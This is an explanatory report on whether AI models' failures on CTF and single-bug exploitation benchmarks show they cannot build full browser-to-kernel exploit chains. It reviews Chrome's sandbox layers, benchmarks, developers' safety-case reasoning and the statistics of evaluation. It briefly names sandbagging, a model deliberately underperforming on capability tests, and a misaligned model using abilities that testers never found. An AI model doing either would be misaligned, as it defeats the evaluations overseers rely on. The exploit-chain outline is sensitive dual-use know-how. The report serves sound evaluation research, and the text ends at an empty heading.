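# What AI failures on easier exploitation tasks show about full-chain exploit capability

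## What is a full exploit chain, and which easier tasks are AI models tested on?

A full exploit chain is a set of exploits that together let an attacker's code run outside the browser's protective barriers when someone opens a web page. An exploit is code or data that takes advantage of a software bug, and one exploit rarely gets past all of a modern browser's barriers. The strongest chains give the attacker control of the kernel, the core of the operating system. In *Zero to Calc in Six Days*, an account from the security company XBOW, Dolan-Gavitt (2026) estimates that before language models, a team of four people needed six to nine months to build a chain against Chrome.

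Developers of AI models and outside evaluators want to know whether a model could build a full exploit chain. Often they test something easier instead, such as a hacking puzzle or the exploitation of a single bug that is already public. Failure on the easier task is then taken to mean that the model cannot build the chain. The strength of that inference depends on what a chain requires and how much of it the easier tasks include.

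AI systems built full chains in 2026. One did so at Anthropic by April, as *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes, and another did so at XBOW in August. Inferring full-chain capability from failures on easier tasks therefore matters now for weaker, smaller and open-weight models (those that anyone can download and run), for judging newly released models, and as a lesson for the next tier of capability, which nobody has tested yet.

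### From a web page to the kernel

Chrome is a good example because its developers publish how its defences work. Chrome loads a web page in a renderer, a process that draws the page and runs its scripts. The renderer contains V8, the engine that translates JavaScript into machine code and executes it. Anyone can reach a bug in V8 by putting JavaScript on a page. *The V8 Sandbox* (2024), published by the V8 project, reports that every Chrome exploit caught in real attacks from 2021 to 2023 began by corrupting memory in a renderer, and that 60% of the bugs behind them were in V8.

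Most of these bugs are logic errors. For example, V8's compiler might omit a second check of an array's length even though a script can shrink the array between the two uses. The next write then lands past the array's end, in memory used for something else.

Triggering the bug may only crash the tab. To get further, an attacker has to turn the bug into an exploit primitive, a reusable ability such as finding an object's address in memory or reading and writing any chosen address within V8's part of memory. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) counts this step among the hard parts of exploitation.

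Without further protection, primitives like these would bring an attacker close to controlling the whole renderer. JavaScript objects would hold raw memory addresses, and an attacker who could overwrite an address could point it anywhere in the process. To prevent this, V8's developers built the V8 sandbox. They reserved one region of memory for JavaScript objects and replaced the addresses with distances from the start of the region, or with entry numbers in a table outside it, so a corrupted value should no longer lead to the rest of the process. They assume that an attacker can already change anything inside the region, according to *V8 Sandbox*, technical notes from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome.

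Getting past this barrier takes another bug, which may lie in code that has little to do with JavaScript. In XBOW's chain, the bug was in the code that handles animated images. The attacker can then reach arbitrary code execution in the renderer, which *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) compares to taking control of an entire tab.

An attacker who controls the renderer is still confined by the renderer sandbox, which the operating system enforces. Chromium's *Sandbox* describes the Windows version, in which a privileged browser process launches the renderers, sets the policy for each and obtains nearly all the resources they use. A renderer normally cannot start another program, access the clipboard or open files itself. Theori's *Cleanly Escaping the Chrome Sandbox* explains that most Chrome exploits therefore need at least two bugs, one to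 run code in a sandboxed process and one to escape from it. Escaping the V8 sandbox commonly requires a third. The renderer sandbox escape usually goes through a component that has more rights than the renderer but must interact with it. XBOW's chain used Crashpad, Chrome's crash reporter, which runs outside the sandbox.

At this stage, the attacker's code generally has the rights of the person using the computer, so it can open that person's files but cannot rewrite the operating system. For that the attacker needs privilege escalation, typically through a bug in the kernel, and exploiting the kernel may itself require several bugs. Linux places its kernel at a random position in memory, a defence known as KASLR, so an attacker who can write to kernel memory does not know where things are stored. Carlini and colleagues explain that a separate bug that lets the attacker read kernel memory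 can supply the missing addresses. They report nearly a dozen cases in which Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model they tested, combined two, three or four vulnerabilities into a working exploit against Linux.

Real chains depart from this sequence in various ways. The barriers are fairly fixed, but no particular technique is needed to cross them. GitHub Security Lab's *One day short of a full chain* (2021) describes how one researcher used three bugs to get from a web page to the kernel of an Android phone, entering through Chrome's audio code rather than V8. Google Project Zero's *From Chrome renderer code exec to kernel* (2025) documents a shortcut on Linux, where renderers could reach an obscure kernel feature that contained a bug, so an attacker could get from the renderer to the kernel without first compromising the browser process. Security Affairs' *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, Day One*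 (2026) reports that a contestant at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in May 2026 escaped Microsoft Edge's sandbox by chaining four logic bugs, which need not involve memory corruption.

### Two end points under one name

Security researchers use "full chain" for attacks that end in different places. GitHub Security Lab uses it for an attack that ends in a privileged position on the machine, which in its own case was the kernel. Google pays up to $250,000 for a full chain that reaches Chrome's browser process. It also uses the phrase for an attack on the security chip in its Pixel phones, for which it pays up to $1.5 million, according to Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M exploits*.

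The Zero Day Initiative, which runs Pwn2Own, offers a separate prize for each stage an exploit can reach. Its 2026 rules offer $75,000 for code execution in Chrome's renderer alone, $125,000 if the contestant also escapes the renderer through the Windows kernel, and $175,000 if the escape uses a bug in Chrome itself. For Apple's Safari, the last two amounts are swapped. Reaching the kernel is the deeper compromise, but judging by the prizes, it is not always harder than escaping through a browser bug.

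This report uses *full chain* for an exploit that ends with code running outside the renderer sandbox, and *full chain to the kernel* for one that ends with control of the operating system. XBOW's chain ran code outside the renderer sandbox but went no further. The web page that Carlini and colleagues describe also gave write access to the kernel, with Anthropic staff working alongside the model on the later steps.

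### What the easier tasks consist of

Many of the tests use n-days, which are publicly known and usually patched bugs. A zero-day is a bug that the software's maintainers do not yet know about, and it becomes an n-day when it is made public. The two differ mainly in how much help is available, since the patch for an n-day shows where the mistake was. A model may also have seen the bug, or even a working exploit for it, in its training data. Carlini and colleagues therefore used zero-days when they wanted to be sure that they were seeing a new ability.

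Capture-the-flag (CTF) pwn challenges are the least like real software ("pwn" is hacker slang for taking control). The solver receives a small program with a deliberately planted bug and must exploit it to read a secret string, the flag. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes CTF benchmarks as synthetic vulnerabilities in relatively small codebases. The collections it lists include NYU CTF, with 200 tasks, and Cybench, with 40.

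Crash reproduction uses real bugs but requires much less than a full exploit chain. The model gets the code of a real program and a description of a known bug, and has to write an input that triggers the bug. In CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 projects, the main criterion is a crash, so a model can succeed without building a primitive. Bug bounties give some idea of how much work remains after a crash. In March 2025, Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* offered up to $7,000 for a basic report of memory corruption in a renderer and up to $55,000 for a demonstration of code execution. For bugs outside the sandbox, the maximums were $25,000 and $250,000.

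ExploitBench covers much more of the exploit chain. In each of its 41 tasks, the model has to exploit one n-day in V8. It receives the vulnerable source code, prebuilt copies to experiment on, a short description and the patch, but no sample input that triggers the bug. V8's normal defences stay on, including the V8 sandbox. The model has 300 turns, each consisting of a round of thinking and one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley score it on 16 capabilities in five tiers: reaching the faulty code, triggering the bug, building primitives inside the V8 sandbox, building them outside it, and taking control of execution. A model can submit as often as it likes and keeps every mark it earns, so it can demonstrate primitives one at a time. The highest mark is for arbitrary code execution in V8's process, so even a perfect score does not include escaping the renderer sandbox.

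ExploitGym has 898 tasks: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The model starts with the source code, a description and an input that triggers the bug, but Wang and colleagues withhold the patch by default. To succeed, the model must use the intended bug to capture a flag that only unauthorised code execution can reach. A second AI agent checks whether it used that bug.

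Each defence in ExploitGym can be turned on or off, and for the main comparison the researchers turned them off and allowed two hours per task. In V8 this removes a whole stage, because an attacker who corrupts memory then has a way into the rest of the process without escaping the V8 sandbox. Lee and Brumley object that disabling this sandbox changes the capability being measured. In a similar test in 2026, Anthropic had Claude write exploits for Firefox. They worked only in a test environment without the browser's sandbox, and Anthropic called the attack one necessary component of an end-to-end exploit.

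| Task | Finding the bug | Choosing the target | Joining stages | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF pwn challenge | Partly tested, in a small program | Left out | Mostly left out | Left out: one success is enough |
| Crash reproduction | Left out | Left out | Left out | Mostly left out |
| One n-day, patch supplied, defences on (ExploitBench) | Left out | Left out | Partly tested, up to the renderer sandbox | Partly tested, over three rounds |
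| One n-day, defences off (ExploitGym's main setting) | Left out | Left out | Mostly left out | Left out: one captured flag is enough |

Choosing the target means deciding which part of a very large body of code is worth the effort. A model can do some of this. In the zero-day searches that Carlini and colleagues ran, Claude first rated each file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. At XBOW, human researchers chose the targets. Having to choose adds work, but it also lets an attacker who gets nowhere with one bug drop it and look for a better one, whereas a model in ExploitBench or ExploitGym has to exploit the bug it is assigned.

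Joining the stages is a task in itself, because each exploit has to leave the process in a state that the next one can use. Dolan-Gavitt describes how XBOW ran a separate effort for each barrier and another for integration, and gave every stage a clean interface so that the team could replace one component without rebuilding the rest. At Pwn2Own, the joined exploit must run without intervention once an attempt begins. The Zero Day Initiative gives each contestant three ten-minute attempts and requires previously unknown bugs for the full prize.

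Cheng and colleagues point out that a real attacker may get only one attempt, but even valuable exploits can fail fairly often. SecurityWeek's *Chrome Sandbox Escape Earns Researcher $250,000* reports that a human-built escape that won Google's top reward worked 70–80% of the time. Failures compound along a chain, so three independent stages that each worked 75% of the time would all work together only about 42% of the time. The same calculation applies to ExploitBench, which counts a capability only if it works in three rounds with different memory layouts. An exploit good enough for Google's top reward could fail that check more often than it passed. However, the model may submit again, and Lee and Brumley accept that their rule gives too little credit to exploits that work only some of the time.

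## Who argues from failures on easier tasks, and what does the argument assume?

Developers argue from failures on easier tasks when they decide whether to release a model and which safeguards to add. Testing directly for a full chain is slow because a model may work on one browser for days, and someone then has to check what it produced. CTF challenges can be graded automatically by checking whether the model returned the flag. OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), cites more frequent releases as a reason to use automated tests.

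### The argument and its premises

In the strongest form of the argument, building a full chain requires a model to turn bugs into control of a program several times, in a huge codebase whose developers have built defences against this. A CTF pwn challenge requires the same thing only once, in a small program with a planted bug. If a model fails at this after many attempts and with good tools, more code and more defences cannot make the task easier. The model's developer can therefore conclude, without testing it on a full chain, that it cannot build one.

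The conclusion follows if three premises are true:

1. The easier task needs only skills that the chain also needs.
2. The test drew out the model's real ability.
3. The result carries over to the way the model will be used, and for as long as anyone relies on the claim.

The argument assumes that a full chain requires every skill the easier task requires. This is stricter than assuming that the task resembles part of a chain. If a challenge depends on an obscure trick that real exploits never use, a model may fail because it doesn't know the trick and still be able to build a chain. A chain may also need many skills that the easier task doesn't, so success on a CTF challenge proves little about full chains, but these extra skills don't weaken the inference from failure.

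The second premise concerns elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, computing power, retries and further training. A model may also fail because it ran out of time, a tool did not work or its safety training led it to refuse.

The argument depends on the third premise because testers examine one version of a model in one setup. After release, users may give the model better software, pay for more attempts or work alongside it, and anyone can retrain an open-weight model. People keep finding better ways to use existing models, so a conclusion that was true at release can become false without any change to the model.

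Real test results are harder to interpret because a model rarely fails every challenge. If it scores 40%, for example, the developer has to decide whether that is low enough to rule out the ability to build a full chain. The developer can't set that cutoff by reasoning alone and needs to know how people who can and cannot build real exploits score on the same test.

### A written template

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues give the clearest written version of the argument in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). They worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and the UK government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. The nuclear and rail industries already use them. The template sets out an inability argument, which holds that a model is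 safe because it could not do the harm even with every safeguard removed. Goemans and colleagues chose inability arguments because they are the simplest and best understood kind. They also say that developers already rely largely on these arguments for current systems, often implicitly.

The template breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each of them directly. In simplified form, the tree looks like this:

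- The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if released.
  - New kinds of attack pose no unacceptable risk, because the developer watches for them and can respond.
  - Known kinds of attack pose no unacceptable risk.
    - The model cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding or exploiting vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. (Similar claims cover other attackers, attacks and targets.)
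      - It cannot do so on two sets of CTF challenges, one for finding vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them.
        - The challenges and the pass marks are good stand-ins for the real activity.
        - The results are accurate, and the testers got the model's best performance.
          - The testers tried hard enough.
          - The model did not deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging.

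Evaluators argue from failures on easier tasks when they test a model on CTF challenges instead of real infrastructure. Goemans and colleagues call this substitution. The evaluator replaces a claim that is hard to test with a similar one that is easy to test, and adds a side-claim that the test represents reality. They call the challenges proxy tasks, meaning tests that stand in for a dangerous activity, and consider them adequate if falling short on either set implies that the danger is of no concern.

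They accept two grounds for believing this. The skills in the challenges may resemble the necessary steps of the real attack, or the scores may simply strongly predict success at it. Prediction is the weaker ground because scores on two tasks can rise together across many models when both reflect general ability, and a new model with an unusual mix of skills can then break the pattern.

A second inference from easy to hard sits higher in the tree. There are too many combinations of attacker, attack and target to test them all, so developers need to test at least the "easiest" ones, which require the least sophisticated capabilities. Goemans and colleagues reason that if the model cannot enable those, there is unlikely to be another area of high concern. An attack that uses a browser full chain is far from the easiest, so a developer who tested only this minimum would never test for it. The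 developer would infer from CTF scores that the model cannot help with simple attacks, and then that it cannot help with sophisticated ones. The last step assumes attacks that are hard for people are also hard for models. Goemans and colleagues present this step as a consequence of choosing the easiest cases and give no separate evidence for it.

They acknowledge many other weaknesses. Evaluators may face commercial pressure to pick tasks the model does badly on. Skills can interact, so scores on separate challenges may not show what the model can do in a real attack. Setting the pass marks requires measuring how non-experts and apprentices perform without the model, but volunteers in a study may not try as hard as real attackers. Some attack methods are secret, so developers may not know what to test for.

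Another weakness is that evaluators may elicit less from a model than others can. People who discover a better way to use a model have reasons to keep it to themselves, and a government may hold private collections of vulnerabilities that would make better training material than anything the evaluators have. Goemans and colleagues suggest stricter pass marks as a partial remedy. They also assume some claims without defending them, including that insufficient effort and sandbagging are the only important ways to miss a capability. Finally, the template treats each claim as simply true or false. If a conclusion depended on five independent claims, each 90% likely to be true, the chance that all five were true would be only 59%.

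### OpenAI's thresholds and tests

OpenAI's published documents show the argument in use. The Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for cybersecurity:

- A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. It could do so by automating complete attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice.
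- A model is Critical if, with tools but no human help, it can find and develop working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened, critical real-world systems. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

A High model needs strong safeguards before release. OpenAI has committed to halting further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, so it matters a great deal whether OpenAI can rule Critical out. Chrome is a hardened system, and a full chain against it is the kind of exploit described in the first part of the Critical definition, although a single chain would not cover "many" systems. A model's failure to build one has less bearing on the second part, because an attacker can also enter a well-defended network through stolen passwords or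 a misconfigured server.

The framework contains both the inference from easier failures and an objection to it. OpenAI writes that it regards any one-time elicitation attempt as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in real use. But if a model scores below preset thresholds on automated proxy tests, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model is neither High nor Critical and recommend no further action. The group can ask for deeper research but does not have to.

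OpenAI publishes a system card, a report on tests and risks, with each major model. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), published in November of that year, the company describes an analysis of past cyber incidents that caused severe harm. It found that each had demanded three skills, and it chose a test for each:

| Skill | Test |
|---|---|
| Discovering advanced exploits | CTF challenges at a professional level |
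| Automating an attack from start to finish | Cyber range, an emulated network in which the model plans and completes an attack in several steps |
| Operating consistently | CVE-Bench, in which the model finds and exploits real flaws in web applications without seeing their source code |

OpenAI treated excelling on all three tests as "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating. It based this rule on the tests' limits. CTF challenges follow scripted paths, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and the cyber range has no defenders who might interrupt the attack. These limits explain why good scores are not sufficient, but not why they are necessary, and a low score can rule out a High rating only if good scores are necessary.

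The claim that something is "necessary" has to rest on the analysis of past incidents, which shows what earlier attackers needed. An AI system that can make thousands of attempts might cause severe harm without being as consistent as those attackers. A model could also be good at attacking browsers but mediocre at attacking web applications, whose flaws call for different techniques. Such a model might meet the definition of High and still fall short of the required score on CVE-Bench. OpenAI notes that flaws in web applications have limited operational relevance compared with flaws in systems or kernels.

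OpenAI rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High because it did not reach the High mark on CTFs or CVE-Bench. But the scores of OpenAI's models on a CTF test rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, drew a similar conclusion from its own challenges. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 9 of 17 medium ones and none of the 6 hard ones. Irregular saw no sign in these results that the model could automate attacks on reasonably hardened targets. This argument assumes that the test showed the model's real ability, which is in some doubt. The older GPT-5 had solved one of the hard challenges, and Irregular had not had time to make full use of a feature that lets the newer model keep working once its context window is full.

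OpenAI repeated the "necessary but not sufficient" rule for GPT-5.2-Codex, which had the company's best CTF result up to then but which OpenAI found too inconsistent to rate High. GPT-5.3-Codex then passed all three tests. OpenAI rated it High while saying it could not be certain the model had High capability. It described the pass marks as "canary thresholds", meaning that once a model had met them all, OpenAI could no longer rule out High capability.

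GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.2-Codex did equally well on CTFs, but on the cyber range GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex completed 8. On CVE-Bench, the web application test used to measure consistency, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex 87%, a difference of about three successes in 102 runs. That small difference helped separate a model that OpenAI had cleared from one that it could not clear.

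Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes the High rating for GPT-5.3-Codex as a conservative posture, since the model had completed none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long, multi-stage attacks. OpenAI assumed a capability it had not seen because the model passed all of OpenAI's own tests. Before that, OpenAI had assumed that a model lacked the capability if it fell short on even one test. OpenAI also inferred failure when scoring the older GPT-5.2 Thinking. In the results published with GPT-5.4 Thinking, it counted four cyber-range scenarios as failures for the older model without a full run, because testing suggested that the model would be unlikely to pass them. OpenAI labeled the resulting score a lower bound.

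By the time of GPT-5.5, the tests for High had little room to show further improvement, as the model reached the ceiling of the CTF set and completed 14 of 15 range scenarios. To rule out Critical, OpenAI used a test much closer to real exploit development, in which GPT-5.5 looked for vulnerabilities in widely used, hardened software and tried to exploit them. The model produced no working exploit of critical severity.

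OpenAI also had to explain why a model that completed nearly every simulated attack could not carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. It answered that GPT-5.5 had shown limited ability in other tests to find and exploit novel vulnerabilities. This argument assumes that a new kind of attack requires a novel vulnerability, but such an attack might instead combine known flaws in an unexpected way.

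### From Sol to Terra and Luna

In July 2026, OpenAI released its flagship model, Sol, alongside the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports results on a new CTF set, because models had already solved most of the old challenges. The new set has 63 challenges that GPT-5.3-Codex had seldom solved even with a lot of computing power. Sol scored 96.7%. Terra scored between GPT-5.5 and Sol, and Luna between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. All three were above the threshold for High.

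To test for Critical capability, OpenAI ran Sol against hardened software, including browsers, in a test called VulnLMP. Sol did not produce a full chain on its own. After ruling out Critical capability for Sol, OpenAI also ruled it out for the other two models, reasoning that both are smaller than Sol and weaker on proxy tests, including its own CTF challenges. OpenAI writes in the card's introduction that Terra was also unable to carry out end-to-end attacks on hardened targets in testing, but its account of the test for Critical describes only Sol's runs.

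Terra and Luna did well enough on the easier task to count as High, so they did not fail it in any ordinary sense. OpenAI used their CTF scores to rank them below Sol and assumed they would rank below Sol on real software too. The conclusion holds only if Sol really lacks the capability and no model that trails Sol on CTFs overtakes it on browsers.

That ranking has some support. The models belong to one family, and their order is similar on ExploitGym, which uses real vulnerabilities. Sol leads, Terra performs about as well as GPT-5.5, and Luna performs about as well as GPT-5.4. Under a comparable rule in the Preparedness Framework, models derived from a parent that is below High ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless there is reason to believe their capabilities have grown significantly.

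But the CTF set mixes pwn challenges with cryptography, web applications and miscellaneous puzzles, so a model with a lower total score may not be worse at exploiting memory bugs. Terra and Luna are also cheaper to run, so an attacker with a fixed budget could run more attempts with them than with Sol. Any error in assessing Sol would also affect the conclusions about Terra and Luna. If Sol could have built a full chain with a better setup, a somewhat lower CTF score is weak evidence that Terra could not do the same.

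Ruling out Critical for one model is also weak evidence about the next. Four weeks after the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, a model it had not yet released.

### Safety buffers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have used a related argument about models that do not exist yet. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute report that Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework both discuss a "safety buffer". The developer tests a model for precursor capabilities, which are lesser skills that should appear before the dangerous ones. If the model lacks them, the developer assumes it is safe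 to keep scaling up until the next round of tests. They think OpenAI's framework and a later version of Anthropic's policy depend on the same idea without stating it.

A buffer requires more than the inference about a finished model does. The dangerous capability must need the precursor and also arrive noticeably later. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the gap may be shorter than the interval between tests, or that a single advance may produce both capabilities at once. In cybersecurity, a new training method might improve a model's work on CTF challenges and on browsers at the same time. The developer would then get no warning, even if every full chain depended on CTF skills.

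### The case that tests give only lower bounds

Barnett and Thiergart's broader objection applies to finished models too. They argue that completing a task proves a model can do at least that much, but that a failure shows much less, because there is no principled way to tell whether anyone has got the best out of the model. Evaluations can therefore set a lower bound on capability but not an upper bound. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) had already warned that models sometimes have capabilities that researchers have not noticed.

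Their main example is GPT-4 Turbo's exploitation of buffer overflows, a classic type of memory bug, on the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. The model at first exploited only 5% of them. Project Naptime then put the same model in a new scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and structures its work. With it, the model exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them when it could try several times. The 5% figure had greatly understated what the model could do.

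They also doubt that evaluators can conclude a model is safe by adding up its failures on separate skills. A model can learn from what it reads and tries during a task, so one that narrowly fails a test of each skill might look safe but still pick up what it lacks during a long attack.

The lower-bound view is literally right, because no series of failures proves that a better method does not exist. OpenAI's framework accepts this view in nearly the same words. But release decisions depend on probabilities, and failures can change those. If skilled testers spent months fine-tuning a model and building tools for it, and it still failed the simplest challenges, it would be much less likely to be capable of a full chain than it seemed before they started. Barnett and Thiergart's wording is consistent with this, since they say that a failure is not strong evidence "on its own". The Naptime result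 shows how wrong a poorly equipped test can be. A well-equipped test may still be wrong, but probably by less.

Barnett and Thiergart make a larger concession about misuse: evaluators can judge whether people could use an existing model for attacks without finding everything it can do, as long as they are better than the attackers at getting results from it. Developers have some advantages, such as versions of the model without safety training and the ability to fine-tune it for hacking. They lose these advantages if someone steals the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, or if they publish the weights themselves. Barnett and Thiergart think that evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not governments, which is close to what Goemans and colleagues concede about private collections of vulnerabilities. The two papers differ mainly over current practice. Barnett and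 Thiergart consider it extremely likely that today's evaluations miss important kinds of attack or fail to draw out what models can do. They worry even more about a misaligned model acting on its own, because it might use abilities that no human tester had found.

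## When does failure on an easier task rule out success on a harder one?

Failing an easier task proves that a model can't complete a full chain only if every full chain includes that task. If the task is merely easier for people, failure is evidence against full-chain capability, and its strength depends on how often models that can complete a full chain fail the same test.

### Necessary stages

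Suppose a tester gives a model control of a renderer and asks it to escape the renderer sandbox by any means. Every full chain includes such an escape, so a model that can never escape the sandbox cannot build a full chain.

The same reasoning works for probabilities. If a model escapes in 2% of its attempts, it cannot complete whole chains more than 2% of the time, because every completed chain contains a completed escape. A chain succeeds no more often than its least likely necessary stage:

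P(chain) ≤ min(P(stage 1), P(stage 2), …)

This holds whether or not success at one stage makes success at another more likely, provided the test gives the model as much time and as good tools as an attacker would.

A CTF pwn challenge is not a stage of any exploit chain, because attacking Chrome doesn't require solving a puzzle program. People who can attack Chrome can generally solve such puzzles, but that may reflect how people learn and need not be true of a model.

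Tests that use one known bug fall in between. A chain that enters through V8 has to exploit some bug in V8, but it doesn't have to be the one the tester chose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model can exploit one V8 bug in ten. It will usually fail a test on a single bug, but if it can find 20 bugs and choose among them, the chance that it can exploit at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

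### A second route

A stage is not necessary if an attacker can bypass it. Many Chrome exploits start in V8, but GitHub Security Lab's chain entered through Chrome's audio code. On Linux, Google Project Zero found a direct path from the renderer to the kernel that did not require compromising the browser process.

The chain needs only one working route past this stage, so a model that never succeeds through V8 but succeeds through another component 20% of the time still gets past it 20% of the time. To rule out success on the full chain by deduction, a tester would have to list every route and show that the model fails on all of them. Nobody has such a list for a browser, because many routes depend on bugs that no one has found yet.

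Researchers who study machine vision have run into the same problem, that a mechanism can be enough to solve a task without being the only way to solve it. Earlier work had suggested that certain visual reasoning tasks require feedback mechanisms, but *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski et al., 2021) showed that these mechanisms might not be necessary.

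Skills can also substitute for each other. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) contrasts weakest-link models of a task, in which the poorest ability sets the limit, with compensatory models, in which a strong ability makes up for a weak one. The barriers in a browser are close to the weakest-link kind, because great skill with V8 is not enough to escape the renderer sandbox. But within a single stage, one skill can often make up for another. An AI model that is bad at working out a memory layout by reasoning might find it by running hundreds of experiments. If an easier task tests only the reasoning, the model's failure may not matter in a real attack.

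### Failure as evidence

A failure that doesn't rule out full-chain capability can still make it less likely. Under Bayes' rule, the size of the change depends on how often capable models would fail the test compared with incapable ones.

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model can build a full chain. Suppose also that capable models fail the easier task 8% of the time and incapable ones fail it 60% of the time. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be capable, and 8 of those would fail. Of the 900 incapable models, 540 would fail. So 8 of the 548 models that fail would be capable, and a failure lowers the evaluator's estimate from 10% to about 1.5%.

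If the testers run the test so poorly that capable models fail it half of the time, 50 capable models fail along with the 540 incapable ones. The chance that a model that failed is capable is then 50 in 590, or about 8.5%, so the evaluator learns very little from a failure.

| Chance of capability before the test (invented) | After failing a well-run test | After failing a poorly run test |
|---|---|---|
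| 10% | 1.5% | 8.5% |
| 50% | 12% | 45% |

The conclusion also depends on the starting estimate. If a model came close to building a chain, an evaluator might start with a 50% chance that its successor can build one. Even a failure on the well-run test would then leave a 12% chance, which is a weak basis for ruling the capability out.

Much of the strength of this evidence comes from how rarely capable models fail the easier task. Lowering their failure rate from 8% to 1% would reduce the result of the first example from 1.5% to 0.2%, while raising the failure rate of incapable models from 60% to 100% would reduce it only to 0.9%. The direct way to estimate the failure rate of capable models is to give the easier task to models that have already built full chains. Before 2026, evaluators knew of no such models, so they had to guess.

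### What zero successes prove

One model scored 0 out of 9 on challenges labelled Elite, but at 95% confidence its true success rate could be as high as about 28%. If the true rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of nine failures is (1 − p)⁹, which falls to 5% when p is about 28%.

When a model fails every one of many attempts, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. It takes about 300 straight failures to bring that limit down to 1%. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored zero on Irregular's hard set, but the set had only six challenges. If those six were a random sample of challenges at that level, the model might still have been able to solve up to 39% of them.

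An attacker may not need a high success rate. A model that succeeds in 1% of independent attempts has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 500. Repeated attempts would help much less if the attacker couldn't recognise a success, but recognising one is fairly easy in exploitation, because the attacker can check whether the code runs outside the sandbox.

The evaluator therefore needs far more attempts than the attacker. To be 95% confident that an attacker who makes 500 attempts has less than a 5% chance of success, an evaluator would have to see about 29,000 consecutive failures, which is hardly practical when one attempt can last for days.

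*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) separates tasks on which a model has effectively no chance from tasks it can solve reliably, with an unstable region in between. A handful of failures can show that a model does not build full chains reliably, but not whether its success rate is effectively zero or 1%. That difference matters to an attacker who can make 500 attempts, since a 1% success rate would produce five working chains on average.

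### Stages and retries

Multiplying the success rates of the individual stages can make a full chain look almost impossible. A model that succeeds at each of four independent stages 30% of the time would complete the whole chain about 0.8% of the time (0.3⁴).

This assumes the model gets one try at each stage and has to start over after any failure. Someone building a chain can instead work on one stage until it works, save the result and move on. XBOW did roughly this when it ran a separate effort for each of Chrome's barriers. If the model gets up to ten tries at each stage and can check the result each time, its chance of passing one stage is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, and its chance of passing all four is about 89%.

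Checking makes most of the difference. If the model tried the whole chain ten times, starting from the beginning each time, it would have less than an 8% chance of completing it at least once.

These figures are about building a chain. The finished chain still has to get through every stage in a single run.

A tester who gave this model one attempt at one stage would record a failure 70% of the time. That result would be accurate but a poor guide to what the model could do with ten attempts and a way to check them.

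### When attempts are not independent

These calculations assume that attempts are independent, but attempts by the same model can share a blind spot, a misleading prompt or a broken tool. Retries then help less, and repeated failures are weaker evidence.

Suppose a model averages a 1% success rate because it succeeds half the time on 2% of targets and never on the rest. Against one randomly chosen target, 500 attempts have only about a 2% chance of producing a success, compared with 99% if every target had the same 1% success rate. An attacker who tries 500 different targets once each still has about a 99% chance of at least one success. Whether retries help can therefore depend on whether the attacker needs to break one particular program or any of several.

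The same problem affects retries within a chain. Suppose that for each stage there is a 30% chance that the model can do it every time and a 70% chance that it never can. Ten tries at a stage are then no better than one, and the chance of completing four such stages stays at 0.8%.

Dependence between stages can have the opposite effect. If success at all four stages depends on the same skill, a model that passes one stage will pass the others. Its chance of completing the chain in a single run is 30%, the highest that the limit on necessary stages allows.

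Nine failures with one shared cause may provide no more evidence than a single failure, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to 95%. In the Bayes example, failing two independent, well-run tests would lower the chance that the model is capable from 10% to 0.2%. If a shared cause meant the model would either fail both tests or pass both, the chance would stay at 1.5%, the same as after one failure.

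There is little direct evidence on how independent real attempts are. *The Hot Mess of AI* provides indirect evidence. Across all the tasks and frontier models in the study, models became more incoherent the longer they spent reasoning and acting. If their mistakes also differ from one attempt to the next, a fresh start may avoid the mistake that ruined the last attempt. That would make retries useful for exploit development and favour short stages with frequent checks over one long run.

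### The pattern the inference needs

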